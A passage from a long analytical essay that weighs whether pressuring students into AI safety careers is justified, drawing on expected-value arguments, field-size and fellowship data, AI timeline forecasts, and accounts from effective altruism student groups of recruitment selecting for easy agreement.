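David Thorstad (2025), in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that people assign the 1% without giving new evidence for it. Anyone can name scenarios with enormous stakes. For example, he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. Countless stories about the far future are incompatible with each other, so most of them must have very low probabilities. The strong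 versions of the time of perils hypothesis also combine several claims: that risk is very high now, that it will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low, without exception, for perhaps a million or a billion years.

Thorstad also points out that repeating the gambit sharply reduces the expected value. If 10¹⁶ lives depend on three independent assumptions, each with a 1% chance of being true, the expected number falls to 10¹⁰, about the number of people alive today.

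Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him, and that the 1% was only an illustration of how expected value works. He denied that his side carries a special burden of proof, since people can reasonably disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with. Mathers, in the same discussion, thought the carols were a poor comparison, because people generally want to avoid disasters and will probably keep trying to, while hardly anybody wants compulsory carols. But Mathers was "far from sure" that Thorstad was wrong. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that assigning a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving a billion years would be overconfident. If he is right, longtermists don't need to rely on tiny probabilities. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* accepts fanaticism, in which case any chance of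 infinite value outweighs everything else.

Thorstad seems right that somebody has to argue for the 1%, and Chappell seems right that a merely inconclusive case for the hypothesis doesn't make the stakes low. Recruiters don't need to settle this disagreement, because the 8 billion people alive now are enough to make the first premise true if the risk is anywhere near the published estimates. They should worry more about using the gambit on the third premise. "Even if there's only a 1% chance that pushing him makes the difference, it's worth it" sounds like Chappell, but it leaves out his exception for opposite possibilities. There may also be a 1% chance that pushing the student makes things worse, by putting off somebody better or helping to give the field a bad name, and unlike the compulsory carols, that possibility isn't far-fetched.

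### What people have defended in print

The writers who did most to establish the stakes were not defending pressure on recruits. Bostrom proposes a rule, "maxipok", of maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it only as a rule of thumb for altruists setting priorities, because "there clearly are moral ends other than the prevention of existential catastrophe".

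Greaves and MacAskill come closer to the fourth premise. They argue that people ought to choose something close to the best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor and no serious side constraints are involved. (A side constraint is a moral limit on how people may be treated that holds even when breaking it would bring better results.) They think this covers a person's choice of career, since taking a job in AI safety doesn't wrong anybody. They also allow high stakes to override minor constraints, and cite Kant's notorious view that you shouldn't lie even to save a friend's life as an example of ignoring the stakes. A recruiter might therefore argue that a small deception is a minor matter too. But that would be her own extension of their argument, since they discuss what Adam should do with his career and not what others may do to influence his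 choice.

In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill deny that their view would justify atrocities. They argue that serious constraints may be absolute, or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. Pressuring a student is far less serious than an atrocity, but the point about alternatives still applies, because a recruiter can nearly always ask him openly instead.

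In 2022 a behavioural scientist published the most ambitious recruiting plan, a "grand strategy", on an online forum for effective altruists. He wanted to recruit all AI capabilities researchers, the people who make AI systems more powerful, into safety work until somebody solved how to align AI with human intentions. Recruiters would talk to them one to one, learn from experience which approaches worked, and train new recruits to mentor later ones. He also wanted research on practical persuasion, including randomised trials, and a campaign to make safety work more prestigious than capabilities work, so that capabilities jobs would be seen like fossil fuel jobs, as well paid but not prestigious. He thought wining and dining researchers might also help, if effective altruists felt comfortable doing it.

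One reader replied that the plan wouldn't work. He said the field, including engineers, had hundreds of thousands of people, and talking to each of them would take at least that many hours. Some prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments and remained unconvinced. He also warned that researchers might find an organised campaign to convert them weird, or even unethical, and might dismiss the danger more confidently afterwards. The proposer agreed with many of these points.

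The plan was high-intensity, but its author didn't suggest deceiving anyone. The trials would need the most scrutiny, because if they measured only how many researchers changed jobs, they would be open to the same objection as choosing opening lines only by how many sign-ups they produce.

Nanda makes a much more modest case, for urgency. He wants introductory material to start with the danger and drop most of the moral philosophy, because each extra claim could lose the listener. He has in mind a conversation of ten minutes or more with an interested person, who can then question whatever seems wrong. He calls scepticism "correct and healthy" at a first encounter, though he also thinks it unreasonable to dismiss the arguments without spending a few hours on them. He admits that a movement built on this pitch might have worse habits of reasoning and fail to notice the next important problem,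 and he accepts that trade-off. This is not a defence of using any means available. After the fraud at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major EA donor, he drew the lesson "don't do evil things for galaxy brained altruistic reasons", meaning reasons too clever to trust (Nanda, 2025, *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*).

The Georgia Tech organisers, who hold frequent one-to-one meetings, defend persistence in much the same way. None of these people defends manipulating recruits, so a recruiter who thinks the stakes justify manipulation has to make that argument herself.

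### Putting the gain and the damage together

A short formula makes it easier to see what the size of the stakes can settle. Let S be the loss if the catastrophe happens, counted in lives. Compared with open recruiting, pressure may bring in extra recruits, whose work lowers the probability of catastrophe by g. It may also do damage, for instance by driving away good researchers, and that raises the probability by d. Finally, pressure harms some of the recruits themselves. Call that harm h, in the same units as S. The net benefit of pressure is then

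S(g − d) − h

and pressure does more good than open recruiting when this comes out above zero.

Suppose g is three in a billion, d is one in a billion, and h is as bad as losing one life. If S is 8 billion, the net benefit of pressure is 16 − 1 = 15 lives. If S is Bostrom's 10¹⁶, the net benefit is about 20 million lives, and h is negligible. In this sense, enormous stakes can justify harm to individuals.

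If d is four in a billion instead and everything else stays the same, the loss from pressure is 8 + 1 = 9 lives when S is 8 billion, and about 10 million when S is 10¹⁶. A bigger S makes h smaller by comparison, but it can't make a negative g − d positive, so it only increases the loss. Someone who is certain that AI threatens everyone alive still can't tell from that alone whether to push a student or leave him to think.

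Pressure can also be more likely to help than to hurt and still be harmful on average. If there is a 60% chance that g − d is one in a billion and a 40% chance that it is minus two in a billion, the average is slightly negative. Greaves and MacAskill argue that it would be "overly pessimistic" to think that funding AI safety is as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems reasonable for research grants, but it is weak evidence about pressure in recruiting, which can backfire in ways that a grant can't.

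The third premise is easier to judge when stated in numbers of recruits rather than probabilities. The following example uses invented numbers. In it, one unit is the useful work of one researcher who joined through open methods, and anyone who leaves has contributed nothing.

| Method | Recruits | Leave early | Worth of each who stays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 10 | None | 1 | 10 |
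| Pressure | 16 | None | 0.8 | 12.8 |
| Pressure | 16 | A tenth | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| Pressure | 16 | A quarter | 0.8 | 9.6 |

Pressure brings in sixteen recruits and open recruiting brings in ten, but each pressured recruit is worth a little less, perhaps because some of them suit the work less well. If all the open recruits stay, pressure still comes out ahead when a tenth of its recruits leave, but falls behind when a quarter do. The break-even point is about 22%. If a tenth of the open recruits also leave, their total value falls to 9 and the break-even point rises to almost 30%. An organiser who counts only sign-ups would miss these differences, because the count is sixteen to ten in every case.

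The table also leaves out harm to anyone except the recruits. Suppose a tenth of the recruits leave, which puts pressure ahead by 1.5 units. If two good researchers who were thinking of joining the field hear how the students were treated and stay away, and each would have been worth one unit, the total for pressure drops to 9.5 and open recruiting is ahead again with 10.

If each unit cuts the risk by one in a billion, the 0.4 units that high-pressure recruiting loses when a quarter of recruits leave are worth about three lives among people now living, or 4 million lives by Bostrom's figure. A recruiter who thinks the stakes are higher therefore has more reason to check how many of her recruits remain after two years.

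## How much one more recruit reduces the risk

The second premise of the stakes argument is that recruiting more people into AI safety makes a catastrophe less likely. Nobody has measured this, and it's hard to see how anyone could. People who believe it usually argue that the field is small, and that if only a few thousand people are working to prevent something that could kill everyone, one more ought to help. That seems right on average. But a recruiter needs to know whether recruiting the particular student in front of her would help, and he may be competing for a job that somebody equally good would take, or starting training that ends after AI systems can do the work.

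### The size of the field, and who it lacks

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in September 2025, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and other work. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. These estimates imply growth of about 40% a year, although a curve fitted to the technical staff numbers since 2010 gives 21%.

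The author searched for organisations with an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. The count is rough. It lists Apart Research twice, with 10 staff and then with 40. A commenter at a Cambridge research centre thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed staff belonged in the count. Another commenter, who works on technical safety in academia, expected most of the errors to be undercounts, because many people do safety research at places that don't call themselves AI safety organisations. Dewi Erwan's October 2026 estimate of two to three thousand probably includes more of these people. Growth of 40% would have brought the 2025 count to only about 1,600 by then.

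By any of these numbers, the field is tiny compared with the AI industry. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on safety at the leading AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

Many more people are trying to get in. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and about one in twenty in summer 2026. Pivotal, a similar research fellowship, typically accepts about 3%, and programmes like it accept 1–5%, according to *Pivotal research fellowship applications are open*. These rates understate the chance of getting into at least one programme, since many people apply to several. Someone with ten independent 3% chances would have a 26% chance of at least one offer, though real applications aren't independent, because the same weaknesses show up in all of them. The number of places is also growing. MATS now runs three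 fellowships a year instead of two, and by one estimate from spring 2026, research fellowships would turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, about as many as Erwan thinks work in the whole field.

Employers mostly want people with more experience or rarer skills than a typical recruit has. At the end of 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said they had too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones, and so hired only juniors who could already work independently. Research managers and heads of operations are particularly hard to find, and a generalist opening may attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of them suitable. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. There is less evidence on policy jobs, but employers there seem to want experienced political operators and people who understand both the technology and the law.

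The field has plenty of beginners and not enough people to teach them. University groups mostly produce more beginners, some of whom will become the senior people the field lacks, though that takes years.

### What the recruit adds

If a job would be filled anyway, the person hired adds only the difference between their work and what the runner-up would have done. This difference is their counterfactual value. If a new researcher would do one unit of useful work a year and the runner-up would do 0.9, hiring the researcher adds 0.1 units a year.

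A recruit's effect is a little larger than that if the runner-up stays in the field. Suppose three equal jobs are held by people whose work is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. A newcomer worth 1 arrives, the others each move down a place, and the person worth 0.7 leaves. The field's total rises from 2.4 to 2.7, so the newcomer has added 0.3, the difference between the newcomer and the person who left. If that person then does something useful elsewhere, the newcomer can take credit for that too.

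*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of five cohorts of applicants, gives some idea of how large the gap is in practice. For summer 2026, about 600 people reached the last stage. MATS made offers to about 120 of them and put another 63 on a waiting list. The selectors can't be very sure that the 120 are better than the 63. In three earlier cohorts, everything in the application together explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in how mentors later rated the fellows. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did once there. When the programme still accepted about 15% of applicants, Ryan Kidd of MATS said that many of the people it turned down were already very proficient researchers or engineers.

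That suggests a small gap for a typical fellow. But many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, possibly because they can't find enough suitable applicants. If that is the reason, a recruit who is good enough to be accepted takes nobody's place, so all of his work is additional, while one who falls just short adds nothing. The MATS analysis also found that mentors' ratings hardly changed over four cohorts, and concluded that the quality of applicants limits the programme more than its selection process does. Finding one exceptional person who would not otherwise have applied could then be worth more than finding fifty good ones. An experienced manager could be worth even more if four juniors can't be hired until someone can supervise them.

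The recruiter's effect also depends on what the student would have done without her. If he would have joined a year later anyway, she has added a year of his work. Her pressure has added nothing if a gentle invitation would have worked just as well.

The table applies these discounts using invented numbers. The starting assumption is that the whole field of 2,000 people cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The table counts only people now alive.

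| Step | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| The average person in the field | 40,000 |
| A newcomer does a quarter as much, since others already do the most urgent work | 10,000 |
| Someone 90% as good would have had the job | 1,000 |
| Only one in twenty of the students she pushes gets such a job | 50 |
| Pressure, rather than a friendly invitation, made the difference for one in five of those | 10 |

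Ten lives per student, before subtracting any damage, is still a lot. It corresponds to lowering the probability of extinction by about one in a billion, which is the size of the gains in the earlier formula. But ten lives is 4,000 times smaller than the figure in the top row, and a recruiter who thinks "each of us saves 40,000 people" is using the wrong row. The one percentage point is also the least certain figure. If the field's real effect is a thousandth of that, the bottom row falls to a hundredth of a life per student.

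### If there isn't much time

Recruiters who expect advanced AI soon have a reason to hurry, because a researcher who starts this year may matter more than one who starts in 2030, and a student who takes a year to decide may lose the year that mattered most. But short timelines also make it less likely that the student will be ready to contribute before advanced AI arrives.

*Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, written in early 2025 after a three-day workshop for organisers in Berkeley, reflected the second point. It argued that human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do 99% of today's fully remote jobs, so "fieldbuilding is on a deadline". It therefore advised groups to prioritise graduate students and skilled researchers who could do something important within two or three years. It recommended favouring selective courses and small gatherings over big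 events, and steering technical students who would need more than three years to contribute towards governance, where there is less to learn. It advised organisers who do good research to protect their time for it. It also told groups to plan for successors, partly because AI timelines might be longer than expected.

One commenter thought this overrated graduate students. He said people with little experience in AI safety had often produced some of the best work, and that with only two years to go, undergraduates would often be the better choice. The author found that encouraging because undergraduates are easier to involve. Neither gave figures. The commenter may well be right about the best undergraduates, and a doctoral student may also have to finish a thesis on another subject. But employers say they are short of supervisors, and a second-year undergraduate can't become one by next summer.

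The advice relied on Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI would be able to do almost all remote work. He put 19% on 2025, 19% on 2026 and 12% on 2027, or a 50% chance by the end of 2027. The first two years are nearly over, and AI can't do this yet. Removing those years and scaling up the rest moves the median to 2032. That shouldn't be used as a current forecast, since Kokotajlo would also take account of how fast AI has improved. But the shift matters to a student who left university in 2025 because someone told him it would probably be over by 2027. He might reasonably have wanted to hear that the forecast gave a 50% chance that AI wouldn't reach this point by then.

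Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) is a rough research note on which AI timelines people should prepare for. It compares timelines by multiplying each one's probability by its leverage, meaning how much good you could do if that timeline came true. People usually argue that short timelines have more leverage because fewer people are preparing for them and the risk of AI taking over is higher. Forethought replies that longer timelines give people more time to learn and to build up the field. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years of that would make it two to six times larger.

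The value of preventing an AI takeover also depends on how good the future would be without one. Forethought estimates that, if AI doesn't take over, the future is 30–50% more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 rather than by the end of 2027, mainly because a very early transition is more likely to leave power in a few hands. So someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks people who can already do the research or policy work may well achieve that larger cut and should focus on the shorter timelines, but funders probably shouldn't. Outreach to students looks "much less valuable" if full automation comes by the end of 2027.

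The percentages are guesses, and Forethought says it isn't very confident in its methods, but the point about students doesn't depend on these numbers. Short timelines are a good reason to contact an experienced engineer this week, but a much weaker reason to pressure a first-year student.

A small example shows when it is worth hurrying a student. Suppose a patiently recruited student needs three years to start doing useful work, and a pressured one needs two because he skips the year of hesitating. Suppose also that a quarter of the pressured students leave before contributing anything, while all the patiently recruited ones stay, and that human research stops being useful at some unknown date.

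| Human research stops being useful after | Useful years per student, pressured | Useful years per student, patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0 | 0 |
| 4 years | 1.5 | 1 |
| 6 years | 3 | 3 |
| 10 years | 6 | 7 |

Pressure does better than patience only when four years are left. With two years left, nobody is ready in time, and with ten, the early start matters less than the loss of people who left. If two, four and ten years are equally likely, pressure yields an average of 2.5 useful years and patience about 2.7. Different numbers could change which does better. For example, if the years just before the deadline are worth much more than earlier ones, staying matters more relative to starting early.

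### When AI systems do the research

The deadline in that example is in reality a gradual change that has already started. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how much research the company's own AI agents can do. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without help completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the completion rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI's staff changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the rise may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

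In a survey of 101 people at the company, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That ought to worry anyone recruiting beginners, because new researchers usually get the kind of task these agents can do, one that takes a few hours and has a clear goal.

Other evidence points to faster progress. According to The Rundown AI's report on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR thought AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup. Outsiders can't fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

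Agents are still weaker at deciding what to work on. OpenAI's researchers complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind one recent model, though they said an agent had helped to produce key insights for its successor. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from August 2026, also found that the best agents did poorly when the research had no well-defined goal. For now, people still have to choose the questions, notice wrong results and supervise. These are mostly senior skills, and hiring managers in the MATS interviews said that automation was raising the bar for new people.

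Automation could also help beginners. If agents write the code, a good student with an original idea can test it in a week without waiting for an engineer, and may need less training before becoming useful. A policy recruit whose job is talking to legislators is harder to replace with an agent. But the long apprenticeship that turns a student into a supervisor is the route most exposed to automation, and a recruiter who asks a student to leave a degree for it should disclose that risk.

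### Recruits who make things worse

Some recruits may raise the risk. A common worry is that someone will learn machine learning to make AI safe and then take a job making it more powerful. Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, listed this among the criticisms of programmes that try to grow the field fast, along with the complaint that they produce more aspiring researchers than there are jobs. Kidd called the concerns real and important.

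There is very little evidence on how often people recruited into AI safety end up working on AI capabilities. The only figure comes from *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), a survey of people who had been through the first four MATS programmes. Of the 72 who replied (46% of those eligible), 78% described their work as alignment research or something close to it, and three (about 4%) said they were working or interning on AI capabilities. Even those three are hard to classify, since one described the work as "Alignment and pretraining". The true share could also be higher, because people who left for ordinary AI jobs may have been less willing to answer a survey from a safety programme.

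Training programmes can also advance AI capabilities by leading to new companies. In an online argument about MATS's record, one participant knew of only two startups with roots in AI safety that sold training tasks or data to AI developers. Another replied that this business had only recently become highly profitable, and offered to bet that many more such startups would appear within a year or two.

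Whether 4% is a lot depends on how much harm each of them does. If a capabilities researcher does as much harm as a safety researcher does good, 4% barely reduces the benefit from the other 78%. Each would have to do nearly twenty times that much harm to cancel it. That seems unlikely for an ordinary engineer, partly because an AI company that doesn't hire him will hire someone almost as good. It is more plausible for a rare person whose idea improves everyone's models. People also disagree about whether to count safety staff at the companies building the most powerful systems as helping or harming, since research that makes a model more obedient can also make it easier to sell.

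A recruit can do harm without ever taking a capabilities job. If a supervisor has time for four juniors and a recruiter persuades a fifth who isn't suited to the work, the other four get less of her attention. Every extra application also takes reviewers' time, and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, urges programmes to send rejected applicants a letter that at least helps redirect them and improve their skills.

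The largest gap in the evidence is what those rejected applicants do next. The MATS survey covered people who got in. For every person admitted in summer 2026, about seventeen others applied and received no offer. Many of them have the technical skills that AI companies pay for. A student who drops out of university to work on AI safety and is then rejected six times still has to earn a living, and nobody seems to have counted how many rejected applicants go to work on capabilities.

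## Whether pressure selects people who agree too easily

A student who leaves a first meeting because the organisers seemed pushy usually doesn't tell them why, and they may never learn his name, whereas fellowships have a list of the applicants they rejected. If the students who leave differ from those who stay, a group can lose one kind of person for years without noticing. Theo Hawking, whose 2022 post accused some EA student groups of chasing numbers, thought these groups were losing people who would have spotted their mistakes.

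Most of the evidence on this comes from EA groups rather than AI safety groups, and much of it is personal testimony. But EA groups sent many people into AI safety, and the newer AI safety groups also rely on introductory courses, one-to-one meetings and workshops.

### Alice and Bob

Hawking imagines two students at the first session of an introductory EA course. Alice has argued with communists, crypto enthusiasts and members of the alt-right, so she is used to hearing arguments she can't answer on the spot, and she doesn't take that as a reason to believe them. When she disputes some of the assumptions, the facilitators thank her, don't really answer, and build the rest of the session on those assumptions, which leaves her unimpressed.

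Bob came to university without much direction and secretly wants someone to tell him what to do. The arguments seem persuasive to him, and accepting them would give him important work and close friends who share his goals. He isn't sure the arguments are right, but he wouldn't know how to tell if they were wrong, and he rather wants them to be right.

An organiser whose funder wants more committed members will probably spend her next free hour with Bob. Hawking accepts that this may be the right choice in a single case. But Bob may be running the group in a year or two, and he will probably use the methods that worked on him. Fast growth makes this worse, because if a movement doubles every year, half its members have been in it for less than a year.

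Alice resembles a friend of Hawking's who raised objections on a similar course, got thanks instead of answers, and watched the group move on. Another friend, who has one of the careers that 80,000 Hours recommends, stayed out of EA because it didn't seem possible to join only partly. Hawking himself avoided his university's group because it seemed to be trying too hard, with its offers of friendly walks and career advice. He changed his mind later because of older members who never tried to convert him. These stories come from one person's circle, and his friends may well be more sceptical than most students.

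Hawking also connects the problem to a shortage of skills. When EA leaders ranked the talents the movement lacked, they put five above technical AI expertise, including management, government experience and the ability to work out what matters most. People with that last ability are likely to look for flaws in an argument before accepting it, so his suggestion that a hard sell would drive them away is plausible. He says less about why it would drive away managers, and only guesses that they would dislike scripts and notes kept without permission as much as he does. If he is right about managers, this matters for AI safety too, because its employers also report a shortage of them.

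Hawking concedes that full commitment matters more in AI safety than in most fields. He thinks one person who works on it is worth more than a hundred machine-learning researchers who find it important but not enough to change jobs. He is less sure about government, where a hundred civil servants who have thought about the ideas might achieve more than one fully committed person.

This seems to favour high-pressure recruiting in AI safety, but it only compares people who commit fully with people who don't. A recruiter also has to consider what kind of fully committed people she attracts. Hawking thinks, though he offers no data, that a few AI safety researchers have most of the impact and that those few all reason unusually well. He concludes that giving up good reasoning to get more researchers "risks trading the best for the worst".

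### What the filter would do

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. A hundred newcomers, 20 of them sceptics like Alice, come to a group's first meeting. Open discussion keeps 25% of both the sceptics and the rest. A hard sell keeps 10% of the sceptics and 40% of the rest.

| Method | Sceptics who stay | Others who stay | Total | Sceptics' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
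| Open discussion | 5 | 20 | 25 | 20% |
| Hard sell | 2 | 32 | 34 | About 6% |

The organiser who uses the hard sell gets nine more members overall but three fewer sceptics. If every other member is worth one unit of useful work, she gets more work done as long as the average sceptic is worth less than four units. Four units is a lot to expect of an ordinary sceptic, since some people who are good at finding flaws never do much else. But if Hawking is right that a few exceptional people do most of the good and nearly all of them are sceptics, the average sceptic could easily be worth that much.

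The share of sceptics could also shrink with each round of recruiting. Suppose recruits bring in people like themselves, so that only six of the next hundred newcomers are sceptics. After the same hard sell, on average, less than one sceptic and about 38 others would stay, so sceptics would make up under 2% of those who stayed. This is an extreme case, because most newcomers find a student group through a stall or a poster rather than through its members.

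The example assumes that a hard sell drives away sceptics more than other people, which is the claim that needs evidence. Sceptics could also stay and change their minds. Suppose the hard sell kept 34 people regardless of how sceptical they were, including about seven sceptics, and five of the seven stopped objecting during the year to fit in. The group would again end the year with two sceptics among 34 members, but the organiser would need a different remedy, because Alice would still be coming to meetings and might start objecting again if someone answered her.

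### Bad targets or tired organisers

Hawking mostly blames the groups' target of producing "highly engaged EAs". Such people are easy to count, and organisers who knew little else about the strategy focused on increasing their number. One organiser told him that if a series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, he would "kind of want to" make those moves.

James, who worked at the Global Challenges Project, which ran workshops for students, accepted nearly all of Hawking's advice but thought the problem had a more ordinary cause. In his experience, most groups were small, somewhat chaotic and not very good at optimising for anything. Their leaders could spare only a few hours a week from their degrees, and it was easier to spend that time with people who already agreed. He recognised the impatience in himself, because when he was new to EA he had argued fervently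 and badly. The conclusions had seemed obvious to him, and he couldn't see why other people didn't accept them.

The two explanations lead to nearly opposite advice. If James is right, more money and staff would give organisers time for people like Alice. If Hawking is right, more money would lead to faster growth, newer organisers and more people like Bob.

Georgia Tech's AI safety group is a small piece of evidence against James. Its leaders find time for regular one-to-one meetings, but they still concentrate on the ablest and most interested newcomers. A very interested student can also be very critical, so this doesn't show that they neglect sceptics. Another reader of Hawking's post talked to organisers at several selective American universities and found that most of them knew a keen recruit isn't necessarily a good one.

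### The retreat and the five students

In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee (2023), a former president of Columbia University's EA group, describes recruitment as both a recruit and an organiser. He took the group's introductory course in the spring of his first year and loved it. Three months after he got involved, EA organisers flew him to San Francisco for a conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one conversations, and then to a retreat.

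At the retreat he felt lost. People kept raising ideas he had never heard of, and he nodded and occasionally said that they made sense. He knew he shouldn't change his mind much after any one conversation, but almost everybody told him that AI safety was the most important cause, and he had no time to read the counterarguments. He went home convinced. Several months later, after reading some published criticisms of EA, he decided that he had been "duped". Meanwhile, he noticed that people rewarded him socially for saying he cared about AI safety and didn't ask him to defend it, but expected him to explain himself when he later expressed doubts.

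By then he was president and leading a course of his own. In its last week he asked each of his five participants to name the world's most urgent problem. Two chose AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. Another two chose global health, and the fifth chose climate change. Banerjee encouraged the two who chose AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, but he didn't follow up with the other three.

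This is the clearest description of the filter, and it comes from the person who was operating it. The group lost the three students because he stopped contacting them, so nobody had to pressure them. James's explanation would fit this as well as Hawking's does. Banerjee had also agreed too easily when he was recruited, and for a while he favoured recruits who agreed easily.

Banerjee's account also contains evidence for persuasion. Every highly engaged EA he knew had settled on AI safety, except those already committed to animal welfare and those with a strong background in biology, who went into preventing pandemics. It looks as though people without a settled view adopted the group's, rather than the group only selecting people who cared about AI from the start. But he suspects that he overestimates how much facilitators influence anyone, and that people who become highly engaged mostly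 had a worldview close to EA's before they arrived.

### What other organisers replied

Several commenters on *University EA Groups Need Fixing* thought Banerjee had misread his own class. One said that two students out of five were weak evidence of groupthink. Another asked whether someone needs a background in climate science to think climate change is the most important problem. That doesn't seem necessary, since most people have no expertise in any major problem and can still have good reasons for choosing one. The first commenter also suggested a better test, which is whether students can explain their view in their own words or only repeat phrases they have heard. Banerjee doesn't say whether his two students could do this.

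A student who had helped to restart an EA club at another university left after an "almost identical experience" to his, because the other members wouldn't engage with criticisms of AI safety. Members who prioritised AI safety found it easier to win recognition and funding, and the student felt sure they could get funding too by pretending to agree. If that is right, the group was also selecting people who were willing to pretend.

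Some commenters had seen the reverse. One remembered senior EAs taking him less seriously because he gave sloppy reasons for agreeing with them. Another had been on both sides of such conversations and confirmed that this happens. The most plausible suggestion in the thread was that student leaders tend to reward easy agreement, while experienced researchers tend to penalise it. In that case, Bob might do well on campus but badly in the field.

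Jessica McCurdy, who led the university groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied that her team worried about the same thing and screened for it. Its most common reason for declining to support a group was roughly that the organisers "agree with" the ideas without understanding them. Interviewers tested applicants' understanding with counterarguments, and told unsuccessful ones to read more and reapply. She admitted that the screening made mistakes. She also defended retreats for giving people time to think about how they want to live, though she called them "high-variance" and wanted everyone who attended one to have another community to go back to.

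The screening is useful, but it starts with people who want to run groups. Alice has usually left by then, so interviews can't bring her back. Screening might still help indirectly if organisers who can state the objections are more likely to answer the next student who raises them.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who also replied, said he had felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of AI risk, and worried that his views would be very different if he had found a different social circle. He proposed that AI safety have its own movement, and student groups have since moved in that direction. Students who join an AI safety group now know its focus from the start, so they don't go through the gradual shift from global poverty to AI that Banerjee describes. But the selection may happen earlier, because doubters have less reason to come to the first meeting.

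### What is known about the people who agree

Researchers have measured the traits of people who like EA, but nobody seems to have done this for people whom recruiters pressed hard. Caviola, Morrisey and Lewis (2022), in *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA*, surveyed 938 students at New York University. After reading a one-page introduction, 25% agreed fairly strongly with EA's ideas. A smaller group, 8.8%, were very sympathetic, meaning that they agreed, wanted to learn more, and scored highly on two traits that predict interest in EA. These traits are willingness to make sacrifices for distant strangers and a preference for helping in whatever way does the most good. Only 14.5% of this group already knew what EA was.

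Of all the students, 27% said they would like an EA newsletter, but only 2.3% clicked on the link, and at most two signed up. So most people who agree easily don't join. Caviola and colleagues also acknowledged that some critical people who need longer to warm to the ideas might be especially valuable, and that a survey of first reactions would miss them.

The researchers who developed the two scales also tested 96 students at the same university for "actively open-minded thinking", which is roughly a willingness to look for evidence against your own beliefs. The students' scores had almost no relation to how much they agreed with EA (a correlation of 0.10, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation), though the more open-minded students were somewhat more willing to change career. If quick agreement were a sign of careless thinking, those students should have agreed less. However,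 the students were reading a page of text alone, and the result might be different for someone at a retreat, surrounded by people who all agree.

Committed members don't look gullible either. *People who pledge 10% of their income to charity* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) reports that people who had pledged to give away at least a tenth of their income were more open-minded than other people. The study's abstract, reproduced in *Other data*, describes a survey of 536 people that compared pledgers with controls from the same countries. Pledgers scored higher on actively open-minded thinking and on enjoyment of hard thinking. This is decent evidence against the idea that EA is full of conformists. It is weaker evidence about recruiting, because the survey didn't separate pledgers who met a pushy organiser from those who read a book, and because people may learn to value open-mindedness, or at least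 to endorse it on a questionnaire, after they join.

The EA group at Yale is one of two student groups that have checked their own admissions. It used to interview applicants for its introductory course and admit the best, until some people who had barely got in became its most engaged members. McCurdy and Woodside then compared interview scores with later engagement in four cohorts. The correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07, and none was statistically significant. Organisers' first impressions did not reliably predict which of the admitted students would stay involved.

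A commenter objected that the group had mostly measured people it had admitted. Height hardly predicts pay among professional basketball players because they are all tall, but that doesn't mean teams should sign short players. McCurdy and Woodside answered that in some terms they had admitted most of the people they interviewed. Another commenter suggested admitting people at random across the range of scores, which would have answered this objection. Engagement also isn't the same as value. The group's ranking put its own presidents at the top, so a brilliant critic who came to only one more event would have scored near the bottom.

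An EA group at a London university got a result closer to what Hawking worried about. It scored applicants on open-mindedness by asking them to describe a time when evidence changed their minds, and those who scored higher later engaged less with the group. The organisers guessed that open-minded people might prefer to read widely rather than go to every social, but the sample was small and they thought the result might be due to chance. A commenter suggested that the question could have measured a tendency to give in to social pressure, in which case the result would count against Hawking's worry.

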